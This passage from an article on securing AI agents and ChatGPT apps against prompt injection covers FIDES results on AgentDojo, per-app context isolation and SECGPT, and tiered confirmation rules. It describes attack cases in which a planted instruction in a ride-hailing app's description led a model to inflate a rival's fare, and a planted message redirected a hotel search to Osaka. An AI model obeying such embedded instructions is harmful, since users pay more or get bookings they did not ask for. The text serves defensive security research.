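Average completion across the four types fell from 84 percent for the unprotected agent to 50 percent for FIDES. A better model recovers some of this loss. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 68 percent with OpenAI's o1, an older reasoning model.

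A better model can't recover all of it, because the policy is meant to block some tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES can't distinguish the user's intended instructions from an attacker's additions, so it stops the agent from acting on either.

Two choices made the security results look better than they might be in practice. AgentDojo doesn't label its data, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where the attacks will come from. Costa and colleagues also left out some attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful, including ones that changed the agent's text but not its actions. Leaving those out is reasonable in a test of actions, but a changed answer is what harms someone who only asked a question.

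### A context for each app

Apps in a ChatGPT conversation pose a problem like that of the batch of strangers, except that the user wants the apps to work together. Wang and colleagues describe how a platform could separate them. The main conversation would belong to the user and the platform. Each time the user needed an app, the platform would open a fresh context for it and supply a summary of the relevant part of the conversation. Anything the app wrote would stay in that context except for its results, which the platform would check before adding them to the main conversation.

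This design would block the attack that sent a hotel search to Osaka, because the attractions app could not write its false message where the model would read it. *SECGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system along these lines and tests it with two ride-hailing apps. A user asked for the cheaper ride. One app offered $57, and its description contained an instruction to add $10 to its rival's fare. In a shared context, the model raised the rival's fare from $51.80 to $61.80 and booked the $57 ride. With separate contexts, it booked the $51.80 ride.

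Separation had few drawbacks in those tests. The system chose the right apps in all tasks where the apps worked independently and in 95 percent of those where they had to cooperate. Separation added less than 30 percent to the running time for three-quarters of the requests. The dishonest app could still have lied about its own fare, because the comparison depended on what each app reported.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their own design, which is that apps return their results as free text, and the model that checks this text is exposed to whatever it contains. They cite an experiment in which no known defence could reliably stop a model from writing the word "purple". Avoiding one word is a much simpler task than telling a helpful note from a planted one.

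They suggest that developers could declare in advance what an app's results are for, such as displaying a list of hotels. This would help most where the results fit a fixed format. Software can check that a price is a number and a date is a date. Neither leaves room for an instruction, although both can be false. Users often ask for reviews and travel advice, which don't fit such a format.

### When combining texts is the purpose

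Some products are built to combine text from different sources. In May 2026, 75 of the 888 ChatGPT apps used the platform function that writes messages into the shared conversation. A recipe app used it to ask the model about substitute ingredients, and a language app used it to request a practice sentence after a quiz. Wang and colleagues argue that removing the function would break many of these apps and would not solve the problem, because apps would still have to return their results.

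Accepting some influence is most reasonable when a bad answer does little harm and the user can easily check it. A traveller who gets a biased hotel suggestion can look at other hotels. The same bias is harder to accept when the assistant books the hotel itself, and much harder when it transfers money.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends restricting agents so that once they have read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. Agents restricted this way can do fewer kinds of task. The paper describes reliable guarantees for general-purpose agents as unlikely with current language models.

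Tallam and Miller propose a more gradual rule. An assistant could read public data after a basic check, ask for confirmation before changing the user's own files based on untrusted text, and go through full checks before sending an email or making a payment. Confirmation works only if users read the requests, and users who see too many start to approve them automatically. Someone who asked for a hotel in Tokyo might notice Osaka on a confirmation screen, but would have no reason to question a Tokyo hotel that a planted review had moved to the top of the list.
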